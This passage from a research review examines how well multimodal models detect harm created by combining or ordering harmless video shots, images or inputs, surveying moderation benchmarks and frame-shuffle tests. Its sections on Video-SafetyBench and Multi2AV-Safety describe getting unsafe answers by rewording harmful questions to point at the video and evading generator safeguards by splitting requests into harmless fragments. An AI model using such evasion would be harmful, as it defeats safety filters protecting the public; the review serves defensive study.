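Wang and colleagues' main experiments never give a model the same shots in a different order, so the detection rates can't show whether the harm depends on the order of the shots or only on their combination. The human study has the same limitation, because participants who saw the parts saw them separately and in shuffled order, and either change could have removed the harm.

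A high score would also not show that a model takes the order of shots into account, because the harmful and harmless videos contain different scenes. A future model could detect 95 per cent of the harmful videos and still treat the sequence P then W the same as W then P.

The missing test would be fairly easy to add. Researchers could swap the order of the scenes in each harmful video and ask new viewers whether the result is still harmful. Videos that stay harmful would be cases of combination harm. Each video that becomes harmless could be paired with its original, and a model's score on these pairs would measure whether it uses order.

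Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) made a comparison of this kind in *The Temporal Moderation Gap*, using 110 participants and short AI-generated clips. The participants would have blocked 70.6 per cent of the clips when the frames ran in order, 16.0 per cent when the frames were shuffled and 12.9 per cent when they ran backwards. So people can recognize harm that depends on order. But shuffling frames also scrambles the movement within a shot, while swapping P and W leaves each shot intact, so the drop from reordering shots could be much smaller.

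### A similar test with still images

Models do far better on a closely related benchmark. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (Lv, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 287 harmful and 287 harmless sets of images. Every image is harmless by itself, but one harmful set shows scattered pills, an empty medicine bottle and a man lying down, which together suggest an overdose. Each model received the images separately or joined into one large picture, with these results.

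| Model | Input | Detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Separate images | 75.6% | 6.3% |
| | One joined picture | 58.5% | 10.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Separate images | 86.1% | 18.8% |
| | One joined picture | 71.4% | 9.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Separate images | 94.1% | 32.8% |
| | One joined picture | 64.1% | 9.1% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | One joined picture | 16.4% | 3.5% |

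GPT-5.4 detected three-quarters of the harmful sets here, but only about one in seven of Wang and colleagues' synthetic videos, even with a policy. Its low scores on video therefore can't come from a complete inability to combine harmless pictures into a harmful meaning.

Several differences between the tests could explain the gap. Lv and colleagues scored verdicts regardless of the reasoning behind them. Their categories include weapons, drugs and fraud, which leave more concrete clues than an insinuation about a minority group. Relevant details are also easier to notice in a set of three or four images than in a video, which surrounds them with other material. No experiment has tested these differences separately.

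The way Lv and colleagues made the dataset probably also raised the scores. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 helped check the labels, and a set received an automatic label only if all three agreed. Human annotators also reviewed the sets, but the process favours examples that these models already understood.

Models that connect images too readily raise false alarms. Claude detected nearly every harmful set but also flagged a third of the harmless ones. GPT-5.4 mistook a hobbyist's harmless exchange for an illegal deal when the images showed tickets or collectibles, cash changing hands and handwritten records. Wang and colleagues' models hardly ever made this kind of mistake, perhaps because they rarely connected the parts at all.

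Joining the images into one picture lowered detection by 15 to 30 percentage points, although the content was the same. The joined version may have less detail, or models may treat it as a single scene. Either way, the drop is a reason for caution about the claim that reasoning is the models' only problem.

OpenAI's moderation service did worst of the systems in the table, but the test is poorly suited to it. Nearly half of the harmful sets in the whole dataset concern hate, regulated goods or financial crime, which seem to fall mostly under categories that the service checks only in text.

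### Benchmarks of implied harm in real videos

Other researchers have used real videos in which the harm is implied, but some parts may be harmful on their own. *HarmVideoBench* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) contains 4,137 multiple-choice questions about 1,379 harmful videos. For each video, one question is about something directly visible or audible, one is about the meaning of the clip as a whole, and one is about its meaning given outside knowledge. The models received 12 frames and a transcript.

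On questions about a clip's overall meaning, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 84.6 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 83.4 per cent, compared with 97.5 per cent for people and 25 per cent for random guessing. When the answer needed outside knowledge, the two models fell to 65.8 and 63.9 per cent, while people scored 96.2 per cent. Cultural knowledge may be a larger obstacle for the models than connecting what is in the clip. That would fit the poor results on discrimination in Wang and colleagues' test, since people often express prejudice through references that outsiders miss.

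These scores are much higher than those on distributed implicit harm partly because the task is easier. Every video is harmful, and one of the options states the correct interpretation. A model that would never have identified the accusation in P then W on its own might still choose "the video implies that the man broke the window" from a list of four. A filter has to identify the harmful interpretation without being shown it, and this benchmark doesn't measure whether a model would do so or how often it would flag a harmless video.

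In *Beyond the Explicit*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) set a task closer to what a safety filter does. They collected 7,110 real short videos from six platforms, including Douyin, Instagram and Telegram, and judged 3,190 of them harmful. Of these, 566 promote harmful values by implication. One combines on-screen text, sound and pictures to present pregnancy as a reason for a man to leave a relationship. Three annotators labelled each video, and their agreement on this category was nearly as strong as on the others.

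The open model Qwen3-VL-8B correctly judged whether a video was harmful 74.3 per cent of the time, and InternVL3.5 78.8 per cent. BERT, an older language model trained to classify the transcripts, reached 78.9 per cent without using the pictures. This suggests that much of the harm in ordinary short videos can be detected from speech. However, BERT had the advantage of training on similar videos, so the results aren't a fair comparison of the models' designs. Wang and colleagues' videos contain only pictures, so they are a better test of whether a model can follow the editing.

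### Models released since

Newer models have since replaced the ones Wang and colleagues tested, and there appear to be no published results on their dataset for GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. The 45 per cent ceiling dates from early 2026. Models have improved quickly on many other tasks, so it could be well below what the best models can do now.

The closest test of newer models used danger that is visible on screen. In *Same Clip, Different Moment*, Vasileva (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and three other models as safety monitors on 925 real clips, mostly of road accidents. She wanted real footage in which danger develops on camera, and she lists Wang and colleagues' dataset among those that use synthetic video. Each model received 31 frames in order, covering five seconds, then rated the risk and decided whether to give a warning.

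Vasileva compared each model's risk rating shortly before a hazard began with its rating shortly afterwards. A clip scored 1 if the rating rose, 0.5 if it stayed the same and 0 if it fell, so a model that did not detect the hazard would average 0.5. People averaged 0.73, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon about 0.67, and Claude Opus 5.5 about 0.59. Claude mostly erred by warning too readily. It gave a warning one second before the hazard began in 57 per cent of clips, compared with 25 per cent for people.

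Even these newer models were therefore somewhat worse than people at following a change over a few seconds when the danger was clearly visible. This result doesn't show how they would handle an accusation made through editing, which depends less on noticing movement and more on understanding what a viewer will infer.

However, Vasileva's method would transfer well. She erased the car, motorcycle or other road user that caused the danger from 207 of the clips, and warnings just before impact fell by 16 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model. A researcher could replace the broken window in W with an intact one and leave P unchanged. A model that had flagged P then W because of the accusation should then stop flagging the sequence, while one that had flagged it only because of the man would still do so.

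## Tests of other ways in which models miss harm in video

A model may miss the accusation in P then W for reasons other than failing to connect the shots. It may have received no frame of the window, or received one and ignored it. A model answering a user's question may also understand what the video implies and help anyway. Researchers have tested these failures mostly on videos without misleading cuts, which makes them easier to distinguish from a failure to follow the editing.

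### Visible harm that models don't report

In *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2025) tested whether models report harm that is plainly on screen. They worried that people who skim a video and trust a model's summary would miss a violent scene that the summary leaves out.

Researchers inserted footage of violence, crime or pornography into 200 ordinary videos, keeping it clear enough for people to recognize. The footage filled the screen for a few seconds, ran in one corner throughout, or covered every frame as a half-transparent layer. They asked five open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, whether the video contained such material. The table gives the average share of "no" answers, which they call the omission rate.

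| Where the harmful footage appeared | Violence | Crime | Pornography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full screen for a few seconds | 99% | 91% | 100% |
| One corner of every frame | 98% | 87% | 76% |
| Transparent layer over every frame | 93% | 82% | 93% |

The rate was above 90 per cent in 31 of the 45 combinations of model, subject and placement.

Cao and colleagues attribute these failures to three features of the models' design. Sparse sampling can skip a short clip, as the earlier calculation for P and W showed. Models also compress each frame to save computation, often keeping only a quarter of the image tokens, so small details in a corner become harder to detect. Finally, the part of the model that writes the answer makes too little use of what the visual part has detected.

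Sampling can't explain the results for the transparent layer, which was in every frame. To test the third explanation, Cao and colleagues compared one model with its own visual encoder, the component that turns frames into numbers. Both were accurate on harmless videos, but the encoder alone identified considerably more of the harmful ones, so the full model failed to use information that its encoder had captured. The fault could lie in how the model combines pictures with text, but it could also be that the model tends to answer "no", which is correct for every harmless video.

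Even when a model answered "yes", it often had little basis for the answer. When Cao and colleagues asked for details, one model placed a theft 59 minutes into a video that lasted less than two minutes, and described a woman in a hospital. A model that makes such large timing errors seems unlikely to detect which of two shots came first, though it could in principle identify the order without identifying the times.

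In this kind of omission, at least one frame contains the harm, so the harm does not depend on the combination or order of shots. More frames, sharper images or a separate check on single images could catch it. Cao and colleagues suggest such a check, using randomly chosen frames. This check would not help with P then W, in which no frame is harmful.

Stronger models now report most visible harm. On the questions about directly visible or audible evidence in *HarmVideoBench*, Wu and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 96.0 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 95.4 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7 94.7 per cent, compared with 98.9 per cent for people. The test was easier in some ways, because it was multiple-choice and nobody had hidden the harm. A program also picked the frames at points where the picture changed noticeably, so it would probably take a frame from each of P and W.

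Overlooking visible harm therefore probably does not explain most of the strongest models' failures on edited video. It may still matter for the smaller models that a platform can afford to run on every upload. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL scored only 73.3 per cent on the same questions when it answered without first reasoning in text.

### Harmless questions about what a video shows

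A multimodal model can also do harm by answering a question it should refuse. *Video-SafetyBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) has two questions for each of 1,132 ten-second videos, giving 2,264 pairs. One question is openly harmful, and the other replaces the harmful words with a reference to the video, so that a question naming an explosive becomes a question about "the device shown in the video". The researchers counted how often 24 models gave an unsafe answer, as judged by a language model that agreed with human markers 91 per cent of the time.

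| Model | Openly harmful question | Harmless wording |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.8% | 19.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 43.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 22.4% | 61.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 41.3% | 74.0% |
| Average of all 24 models | 39.1% | 67.2% |

The videos were the same in both columns, so the models must have relied heavily on the wording to recognize danger. Liu and colleagues suggest that training taught models to refuse harmful text but not to be as cautious about harmful pictures. The results can't show whether internal signals of refusal were weak or never arose. Larger models were no safer. In the Qwen2.5-VL family, the rate of unsafe answers to the harmlessly worded questions rose from 68.7 per cent at 7 billion parameters to 74.0 per cent at 72 billion, perhaps because more capable models are better at doing what users ask.

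An instruction to refuse harmful text or images helped less here than on four benchmarks that use still images. It reduced unsafe answers from one open model by about 17 per cent.

The harm in these pairs comes from combining text with video, not from combining shots. The videos normally have no cuts, because Liu and colleagues made each one by animating a single picture. Many of the videos also aren't harmless by themselves, because they show the dangerous object that the question no longer names.

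They also report that video produced unsafe answers 8.6 per cent more often than still images, and they attribute this to the sequence of frames. When they increased the input from one frame to 64, Qwen2.5-VL-72B's rate of unsafe answers to harmlessly worded questions rose from 66.9 to 77.2 per cent. But adding frames also lengthens the input, which might weaken a model's caution whatever order the frames are in. Comparing the same frames in true and random order would separate these explanations. A single frame already produced an unsafe answer two-thirds of the time, so most of the failures did not need a sequence.

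An edited video could expose the same weakness. If a user uploads P then W and asks for a caption describing what the man did, the request looks innocent, but a model that complies will state the accusation. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that models would often comply, but they didn't test such a case. The models they tested also date from 2024 and early 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to what today's models would do.

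### Meaning that a video implies

Wu and colleagues designed *HarmVideoBench* partly because a model can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. Its questions about a clip's overall meaning are the most relevant to harm created by editing. They cover ridicule, incitement and similar messages, which a clip may convey through mocking narration, editing choices or captions that contrast with the pictures.

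The best model scored about 13 points below people on these questions, but only about 3 points below them on questions about visible evidence. Some of that difference probably comes from failing to relate one part of a clip to another. But the benchmark does not score editing and narration separately, and the models had a transcript, so they could have answered many questions from the words. The benchmark therefore gives some evidence about combination in a broad sense, but none about the order of shots.

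When models answered wrongly, they often restated what the clip showed or chose a general moral remark instead of a specific harm. Sometimes they inferred a harm that the evidence didn't support. Models also scored lower on the Chinese videos than on the whole set, particularly on questions that needed outside knowledge. Wu and colleagues attribute this more to slang and local history than to the language itself.

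Models seem to do much better when they are given a list of answers to choose from. In Wu and colleagues' test, Qwen3-VL-8B chose the right overall meaning 63.7 per cent of the time. In *Beyond the Explicit*, Li and colleagues asked a model of the same family and size to sort real videos into four harmful categories and a harmless one. It correctly placed only 27 of the 172 videos (16 per cent) that promote harmful values by implication. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different videos.

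Wu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on questions from their benchmark, which raised its score on overall meaning from 63.7 to 83.0 per cent, about level with GPT-5.5. A further method, which checks whether a question needs outside knowledge and looks up related examples if it does, raised the score to 86.4 per cent. Part of the gain may come from familiarity with how the questions are written, because the same process produced the training and test questions.

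### Causal and analogical montage

Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested montage more directly in *MetaphorVU*. They collected 860 videos with figurative meanings from Kuaishou and sorted them into eight types, including two based on the montage theories of Kuleshov, Pudovkin and the Soviet director Sergei Eisenstein. In causal montage, successive shots lead viewers to infer that one thing caused another. P then W has this structure. In analogical montage, similar shots lead viewers to compare two things, as with the rats and the families.

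The researchers removed the sound and subtitles, so the models had to work out the meaning from the pictures and a short title giving background. Each model wrote an interpretation, and a language model scored it from 0 to 100 against a human reference. On a sample of 100 answers, these scores correlated closely with human scores (0.85, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

| | Causal montage (54 videos) | Analogical montage (171 videos) | All eight types |
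|---|---|---|---|
| People | 72.0 | 81.5 | 83.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.5 | 55.7 | 61.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 49.4 | 58.9 | 63.8 |
| GPT-5 | 45.0 | 55.4 | 63.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 33.2 | 45.0 | 52.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 12.4 | 23.5 | 33.8 |

Gemini 3 Pro scored 22.6 points below people on both causal and analogical montage. GPT-5 scored 27.0 points below people on causal montage and 26.1 below on analogical montage. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best model score on causal montage, but was still 18.5 points below people. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the gap may now be smaller.

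The human scores are less certain than they look in the table because they come from only 100 videos across all eight types. A representative sample of that size would include about six examples of causal montage. People scored lower on causal montage than on any other type. If that isn't due to chance, viewers may disagree more about implied causes than about symbols or mood, and some of the models' "wrong" answers may be reasonable interpretations.

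Montage videos may be hard for models because they are long and have a lot going on, rather than because of how they are edited. GPT-5 was only 11 points below people on videos that rely on colour and lighting, but 32 points below on acted stories, which don't depend on montage in the same way. On average, the colour and lighting videos last 13 seconds, the montage videos nearly a minute and the acted stories almost a minute and a half.

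Li and colleagues also examined the models' reasoning. Only 10.7 per cent of Gemini 3 Pro's faults came from misrecognizing something in the video. In the rest, it either failed to link what it saw to an underlying idea or made a link that was shallow or wrong. This fits Wang and colleagues' view that perception isn't the main obstacle. But these faults concern links between a picture and an idea, such as pigs in tailcoats and a ruling class. To understand P then W, a model must link one shot to another, and these figures don't measure how often models fail to do that.

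Li and colleagues built a network of 54,687 concepts taken from written metaphors to help with the first kind of link, and gave the models related concepts to consider. Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 49.4 to 57.2 on causal montage, but only from 58.9 to 59.1 on analogical montage. The network should have been most useful for analogies, so the larger gain on causal montage may be partly due to the small number of causal videos.

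The selection of videos probably favoured the models. Li and colleagues began with videos with more than 150 comments, used GPT-5 to look for signs of figurative meaning in the comments and other text, and used Gemini 3 Pro to check the results against the videos. People made the final choice, but only from the videos that had passed both models' checks.

*MetaphorVU* is good evidence that models struggle with meanings that depend on combining shots. It doesn't test harm, because its videos criticize society or reflect on life as often as they attack anyone. It also doesn't isolate the effect of shot order. A model could score well on causal montage by recognizing a likely cause and a likely effect. Such a model would give the same answer if the shots were swapped.

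### Harmless inputs to video generators

Some video generators now accept pictures, sound and existing video as well as text, so a user can spread a harmful request across several inputs. In *Multi2AV-Safety*, Jiang, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested four generators on up to 11,024 harmful requests. In 1,450 of these, every input was harmless on its own, and half of those requests split an event into fragments that had to come in a certain order.

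Three experts judged whether each resulting video contained the intended harm. When a request combined two harmless inputs, the open generator LTX-2 produced a harmful video 85.7 per cent of the time. The rates were 67.0 per cent for daVinci-MagiHuman, 61.9 per cent for MiniMax-H3 and 24.3 per cent for Seedance 2.0, a commercial service with its own safeguards. Seedance's rate rose to 44.5 per cent with three inputs and 74.0 per cent with four, although only 50 requests had four.

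Checking the finished videos automatically didn't work well either. Jiang and colleagues asked three multimodal models to judge all 32,592 videos. By majority vote, the models called 49 per cent harmful, while the experts put the figure at 76 per cent. Even if every video the models flagged was harmful, they detected only 65 per cent of the harmful videos. Jiang and colleagues found that the missed harm included some that came from sound and picture together, but also harmful writing and symbols visible in the frames.

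They also tested filters that check requests before generation. The table compares openly harmful requests with requests split into ordered fragments. The false-alarm rates come from a separate set of 550 harmless requests.

| Filter | Detected, openly harmful | Detected, ordered fragments | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni | 73.8% | 48.8% | 10.2% |
| GuardReasoner-Omni | 85.9% | 52.1% | 24.0% |
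| PerceptGuard | 85.4% | 91.7% | 8.5% |

The first two filters detected far fewer of the fragmented requests, although both received every input. SafeWatch detected only a fifth of the requests it could process, including openly harmful ones. Its designers built it for finished videos, so this test was unusually hard.

Jiang and colleagues developed PerceptGuard themselves. They trained it to score a whole request at least 0.2 above the highest score of any single input when harmless inputs combine into something harmful, and to keep the increase to 0.05 or less when the combination is harmless too. If P scores 0.10 and W scores 0.15, taking the maximum would give the pair 0.15 in either order, but PerceptGuard is trained to give it at least 0.35 when the pair makes a false accusation and at most 0.20 when it doesn't. A score of 0.35 would still fall below the filter's threshold of 0.5, so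 the training also uses ordinary labels for whole requests.

This rule accounts for only part of the improvement. A version trained on only ordinary labels detected 82.5 per cent of the fragmented requests. Adding the rule raised this to 87.3 per cent, and training the model to explain its verdicts and to recognize the type of request raised it to 91.7 per cent. Much of the advantage over the other filters therefore seems to come from the training examples.

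PerceptGuard's training data included 282 requests written as ordered fragments, all of them harmful. Jiang and colleagues used different scenarios for training and testing, but PerceptGuard could still have learned to treat any request in fragments as suspicious. The false-alarm figures can't rule this out, because the researchers made the 550 harmless requests by removing the harmful inputs from openly harmful ones, not by writing harmless sequences.

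The benchmark is therefore a good test of harm that comes from combining fragments, but it doesn't establish whether their order matters. The fragments are supposed to be harmful only in sequence, yet the results don't compare them with the same fragments rearranged. Ordinary storyboards also describe films as sequences of fragments, so a company would need to know how often PerceptGuard blocks such storyboards before relying on it.

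## Whether video models use the order of frames

Most multimodal models receive a video's frames in sequence, so their design allows them to distinguish P then W from W then P, but they may not use the order. To find out whether they do, researchers scramble the frames, remove them, or examine what the model computes internally. They have mostly tested small open models, and almost always with questions about movement or events rather than harm.

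### Shuffling, removing frames and probing

In a shuffle test, a model answers the same questions twice, once with the frames in true order and once with them in random order. If it answers 62 of 100 questions correctly with true order and 58 with random order, the advantage of true order is four percentage points. Researchers usually compute a confidence interval for this difference by resampling the videos many times and recalculating the difference each time.

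A large drop in accuracy on shuffled video is good evidence that the model was using order, although some of the drop may come from how strange a shuffled video looks. A small drop is harder to interpret. The model may ignore order, the question may be answerable without it (such as what colour a car was), or the model may work out the original sequence from clues in the frames. Gains and losses can also cancel out. On a 100-question test, a four-point drop could mean that the model lost 20 correct answers and gained 16 others.

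The no-frames control measures how well a model does from the question alone. If the model scores 45 per cent without video and 50 per cent with the full video, the question's wording and general knowledge could account for most of its accuracy, so shuffling the frames could lower its score only slightly.

A linear probe tests what information the model holds. Researchers record the model's internal activations while it processes many videos, then train a simple classifier to predict something from them, such as whether an object speeds up. If the classifier succeeds on new videos, the activations contain that information in a form it can read, though the model may not use the information to answer. If the classifier fails, the information may still be there in a form that a simple classifier can't read.

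Shuffling frames is also a poor imitation of editing. If a model receives three frames from P and three from W, they can appear in 20 patterns, only one of which puts all of W before all of P. A random shuffle therefore produces the harmless version 5 per cent of the time. It usually produces a flicker between the man and the window that no editor would make.

### Benchmarks that need little order

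Models can do well on many video benchmarks without using the order of frames. In *Seeing the Arrow of Time in Large Multimodal Models*, Xue, Luo and Grauman (2025) played videos from eight benchmarks forwards and backwards to three open models. For each question, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much the model's probabilities for the possible answers changed. If a model gives "speeding up" a probability of 0.9 when the video plays forwards and 0.1 when it plays backwards, and the only other answer is "slowing down", the divergence is about 1.76. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.5, the divergence is about 0.02.

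TVBench, Vinoground and TempCompass depended strongly on playback direction. VITATECS, TemporalBench and NExT-QA depended on it much less, although the first two were designed to test understanding of time. This method is partly circular, because a benchmark will seem not to need frame order if the models used to measure it ignore that order. Xue and colleagues reduced the problem by choosing models whose accuracy on TVBench fell clearly when the videos ran backwards, but human answers would be more reliable.

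They also asked models whether a video was playing forwards or backwards. The open models they tested scored almost exactly at chance, because nearly all of them gave the same answer for every video. GPT-4o scored 52.8 and 54.0 per cent on two sets of clips, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 51.4 and 52.8 per cent. But GPT-4o chose correctly between captions for the forward and reversed versions of a video 69.5 per cent of the time, so it could use direction to some extent when the question was about what happened.

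*IsoVRBench* (2026) tested whether reward models, which score the quality of generated videos, could tell a video from a shuffled copy. The models' rankings on published benchmarks didn't predict how well they did this. Xue and colleagues found TempCompass sensitive to direction, but despite its name, reward models' results on it instead tracked whether they detected that a video didn't match its prompt. A platform that chooses a filter by its score on a general video benchmark therefore learns little about whether the filter would respond to the order of P and W.

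### Results from small and medium-sized models

Sadhu and Cooper (2026), in *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video—Language Models About Time?*, take the Kuleshov effect and montage as a reason to test whether models respond to order. They trained four open models of 4 to 12 billion parameters using reinforcement learning that rewarded answers a program could check. Some training used questions about simulated collisions, some used tasks such as putting shuffled sections of real video back in order, and some mixed the two. They then tested the original and trained models with ordered frames, shuffled frames and no frames.

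The confidence interval for the advantage of true frame order included zero in 38 of 41 combinations of model, training and test. The estimated advantage was positive in 22 combinations, negative in 17 and exactly zero in two. Even if order never mattered, about two of the 41 intervals would be expected to exclude zero by chance, so the three that did are weak evidence of an advantage.

The tests could easily have missed a modest effect, though. The median interval was 10.2 points wide, so a true advantage of four or five points would often go undetected. Sadhu and Cooper stress that an interval containing zero doesn't show the two conditions are equivalent. They also didn't check whether answering each question required knowing the order of the frames. One of their three test sets came from NExT-QA, which Xue and colleagues had found relatively insensitive to playback direction. The models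 also received only eight frames, which may have missed the relevant movement.

After training on collisions, the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL improved from 37.1 to 41.9 per cent on new collision questions with ordered frames. In a control with no frames, it improved more, from 17.1 to 27.6 per cent. Random guessing would give 25 per cent, so the model may partly have learned to give its answers in the required format. Without this control, the improvement with ordered frames might have looked like a better understanding of collisions.

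By contrast, the same training raised the 4-billion-parameter version's accuracy from 16.2 to 35.2 per cent with ordered frames, but only from 20.0 to 22.9 per cent with shuffled ones. This was one of the three clear advantages for true order. It suggests that training can teach a small model to use frame order, though the result comes from a single training run.

Recognizing emotion in a moving face should depend on order, because a smile can appear and fade within a second. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (Agarwal, Tsaftaris and colleagues, 2026) tested eight multimodal models and two specialized video classifiers on two sets of clips. Shuffling the frames lowered the specialized classifiers' F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms, by 15 to 16 per cent, but barely changed the results of most of the multimodal models. The accuracy of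 Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model, fell from 38.7 to 38.2 per cent on one set and from 63.3 to 61.2 per cent on the other.

This study is more informative than a shuffle test alone because it includes specialized classifiers, which did worse when the frames were shuffled. This suggests that the order of the frames contained useful information. But the classifiers had trained on ordered video, so shuffled frames may have disrupted them for other reasons. At least some of the multimodal models received about one frame per second, while the briefest expressions last a quarter to half a second, so these models were missing much of the movement even when the frames were in order.

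The emotion results alone can't support Agarwal and colleagues' general conclusion that the models' architecture makes them ignore the order of frames, and other tests contradict it. In *Moment-Video*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,000 questions about brief events, such as an object changing direction, and found that shuffling the frames lowered the accuracy of three open models of about 30 billion parameters.

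| Model | True order | Shuffled | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27.3% | 19.4% | −7.9 |
| InternVL3.5-30B | 17.8% | 15.4% | −2.4 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 24.4% | 19.2% | −5.2 |

The drops are small partly because the models answered few questions correctly to begin with. Qwen still lost more than a quarter of its accuracy. Accuracy hardly changed on questions about whether an event happened at all, which a single frame can often show. On questions that required counting repeated events, it fell from 21.4 to 11.0 per cent for Qwen and from 17.2 to 8.1 per cent for Gemma.

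On a subset of 300 questions, Liu and colleagues removed the frames that showed the key event. This lowered accuracy by 7.7 to 15.0 points, a larger drop than shuffling caused on the full set. The models' accuracy therefore seems to depend more on whether the event is shown than on where it falls in the sequence. They may detect harm that comes from the combination of shots more easily than harm that depends on their order, though both also require the model to infer what the shots imply.

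### Expected sequences and actual ones

A model may detect the order of events in a video but still answer with their usual order. Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *What Happens When*, gave models instructional videos with three to six events each and asked them to put written descriptions of the events in the order shown. The researchers then rearranged the events in the videos and asked again. In one example, GPT-4o correctly listed the steps of making a campfire: arranging the stones and pine needles, lighting the needles, and looking at the ashes. When the researchers swapped the first and last steps, it gave the same answer.

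| Model | Correct, original order | Correct, events rearranged | Same answer both times, among videos it got wrong only after rearrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.8% | 2.1% | 80.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.6% | 1.8% | 85.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 32.6% | 2.6% | 93.2% |

These figures come from one of two collections of videos, and the other gave similar results. Rearranging the events changed the correct answer, but the models mostly kept their original answers. The large drop is therefore evidence that the models were not using the order, unlike a drop in an ordinary shuffle test.

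Ahn and colleagues also made videos with no expected sequence by joining unrelated clips, such as people swimming and eating spaghetti. The abrupt cuts make these videos closer to edited video than most material in this field. GPT-4o listed all the clips in the right order for 80.0 per cent of four-clip videos, Gemini 1.5 Pro for 78.0 per cent and people for 85 per cent. For eight-clip videos, the figures were 51.7, 59.3 and 80 per cent.

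Most open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters did far worse. The best existing one identified 81 per cent of the events in the four-clip videos but got the whole sequence right only 23 per cent of the time. Additional training on detailed descriptions of successive events, combined with a prompt to describe the video before answering, raised the share of fully correct sequences to 41.7 per cent.

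GPT-4o could therefore follow a short series of cuts, and it probably failed on the campfire video because it relied on the usual procedure. A model with the same habit might expect a man beside a broken window to be the culprit and describe W then P as though he had arrived first, turning a harmless video into an accusation. Or it might assume that the window was already broken when he arrived, and miss the accusation in P then W. Nobody seems to have measured which assumption models make, or whether it depends on the man's apparent ethnicity.

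### A shuffle test on GPT-5

*TimeBlind* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest result from a leading commercial model. It uses 600 matched pairs of short videos that show the same people and objects but differ in what happens over time. In one pair, for example, a person shakes a cup in one video and holds it still in the other. Each pair has two questions, and the correct answer to each question is different for the two videos. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both questions correctly for both videos, which random guessing would achieve 6.3 per cent of the time.

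GPT-5 succeeded on 46.3 per cent of the pairs with ordered frames, 3.0 per cent with shuffled frames, 4.5 per cent with a single frame and 1.5 per cent with no video. On individual questions, shuffling lowered its accuracy from 77.3 to 49.6 per cent, about the 50 per cent expected from guessing. GPT-5 therefore relied on frame order for almost all of its success, so not all multimodal models ignore order when a question requires it.

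But even the best model in the test, Gemini 3 Pro, doesn't use order reliably. It succeeded on 48.2 per cent of pairs, compared with 98.2 per cent for people and 13.6 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On questions about how several events relate in time or cause one another, which are the most relevant to P and W, Gemini scored 58.3 per cent and GPT-5 scored 48.4 per cent.

More frames helped only up to a point. Gemini improved to 56.2 per cent at five frames per second but fell to 49.7 per cent at ten. GPT-5 did about as well with eight frames as with 32. Extra frames also made little difference in the test of distributed implicit harm by Wang and colleagues.

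The effect of shuffling frames varies greatly between tests, as the table shows. The TVBench figures come from Luan and colleagues, who tested models before and after training them on motion.

| Test and model | True order | Shuffled | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated collisions, Qwen3-VL-8B | 37.1% | 40.0% | 25% |
| Emotions in faces, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.3% | 61.2% | 14% |
| TVBench, Qwen3.5-9B | 56.1% | 37.6% | 33% |
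| *TimeBlind*, single questions, GPT-5 | 77.3% | 49.6% | 50% |

The two tests designed to need order show by far the largest drops, even though one of the models in them has only 9 billion parameters. This suggests that much of the disagreement between studies comes from differences in their questions. Even a small open model can use order, and a commercial model can seem to ignore it if the questions or the frame sampling give it little opportunity to use it.

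GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are no longer the best models, and there don't seem to be any published shuffle tests of GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. These newer models may well score much closer to people on *TimeBlind*. But its videos average about eight seconds and its questions are about visible events, so even a perfect score wouldn't show whether a model can infer an accusation from the order of two shots.

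### Training data that only order can explain

Luan and colleagues tried to teach models to use order by removing every other way to find the answer. Their method, ORDO, relies on the proof that no order-blind model can beat the majority guess when both labels come with the same sets of frames. They generated 4,000 clips of simple motion, such as a ball speeding up, an object moving left, or two objects starting one after the other. Besides playing clips backwards, they used two techniques to keep static clues out:

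- **Matched paths:** an object moving at constant speed covers the same path, between the same endpoints, as one that speeds up or slows down.
- **Even coverage:** an object that swings back and forth spends its time evenly across the same stretch however many swings it makes, so its positions reveal almost nothing about the count.

Training on artificial clips can reduce a model's performance on real ones. Sadhu and Cooper's 8-billion-parameter model lost 26.7 points on questions about real videos after training on simulated collisions. Luan and colleagues guarded against this by mixing in real videos and penalizing the model for departing from its original answers to them.

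They tested the trained models on four benchmarks of motion and order. As a control, they trained other copies on the same clips with the frames shuffled.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3-VL-8B | Molmo2-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy before training | 56.6% | 54.6% | 56.5% |
| Change after ORDO | +7.6 | +4.9 | +5.1 |
| Change after training on shuffled frames | +0.8 | −0.8 | +0.2 |
| Change after ORDO on TOMATO alone | +21.7 | +13.8 | +17.3 |

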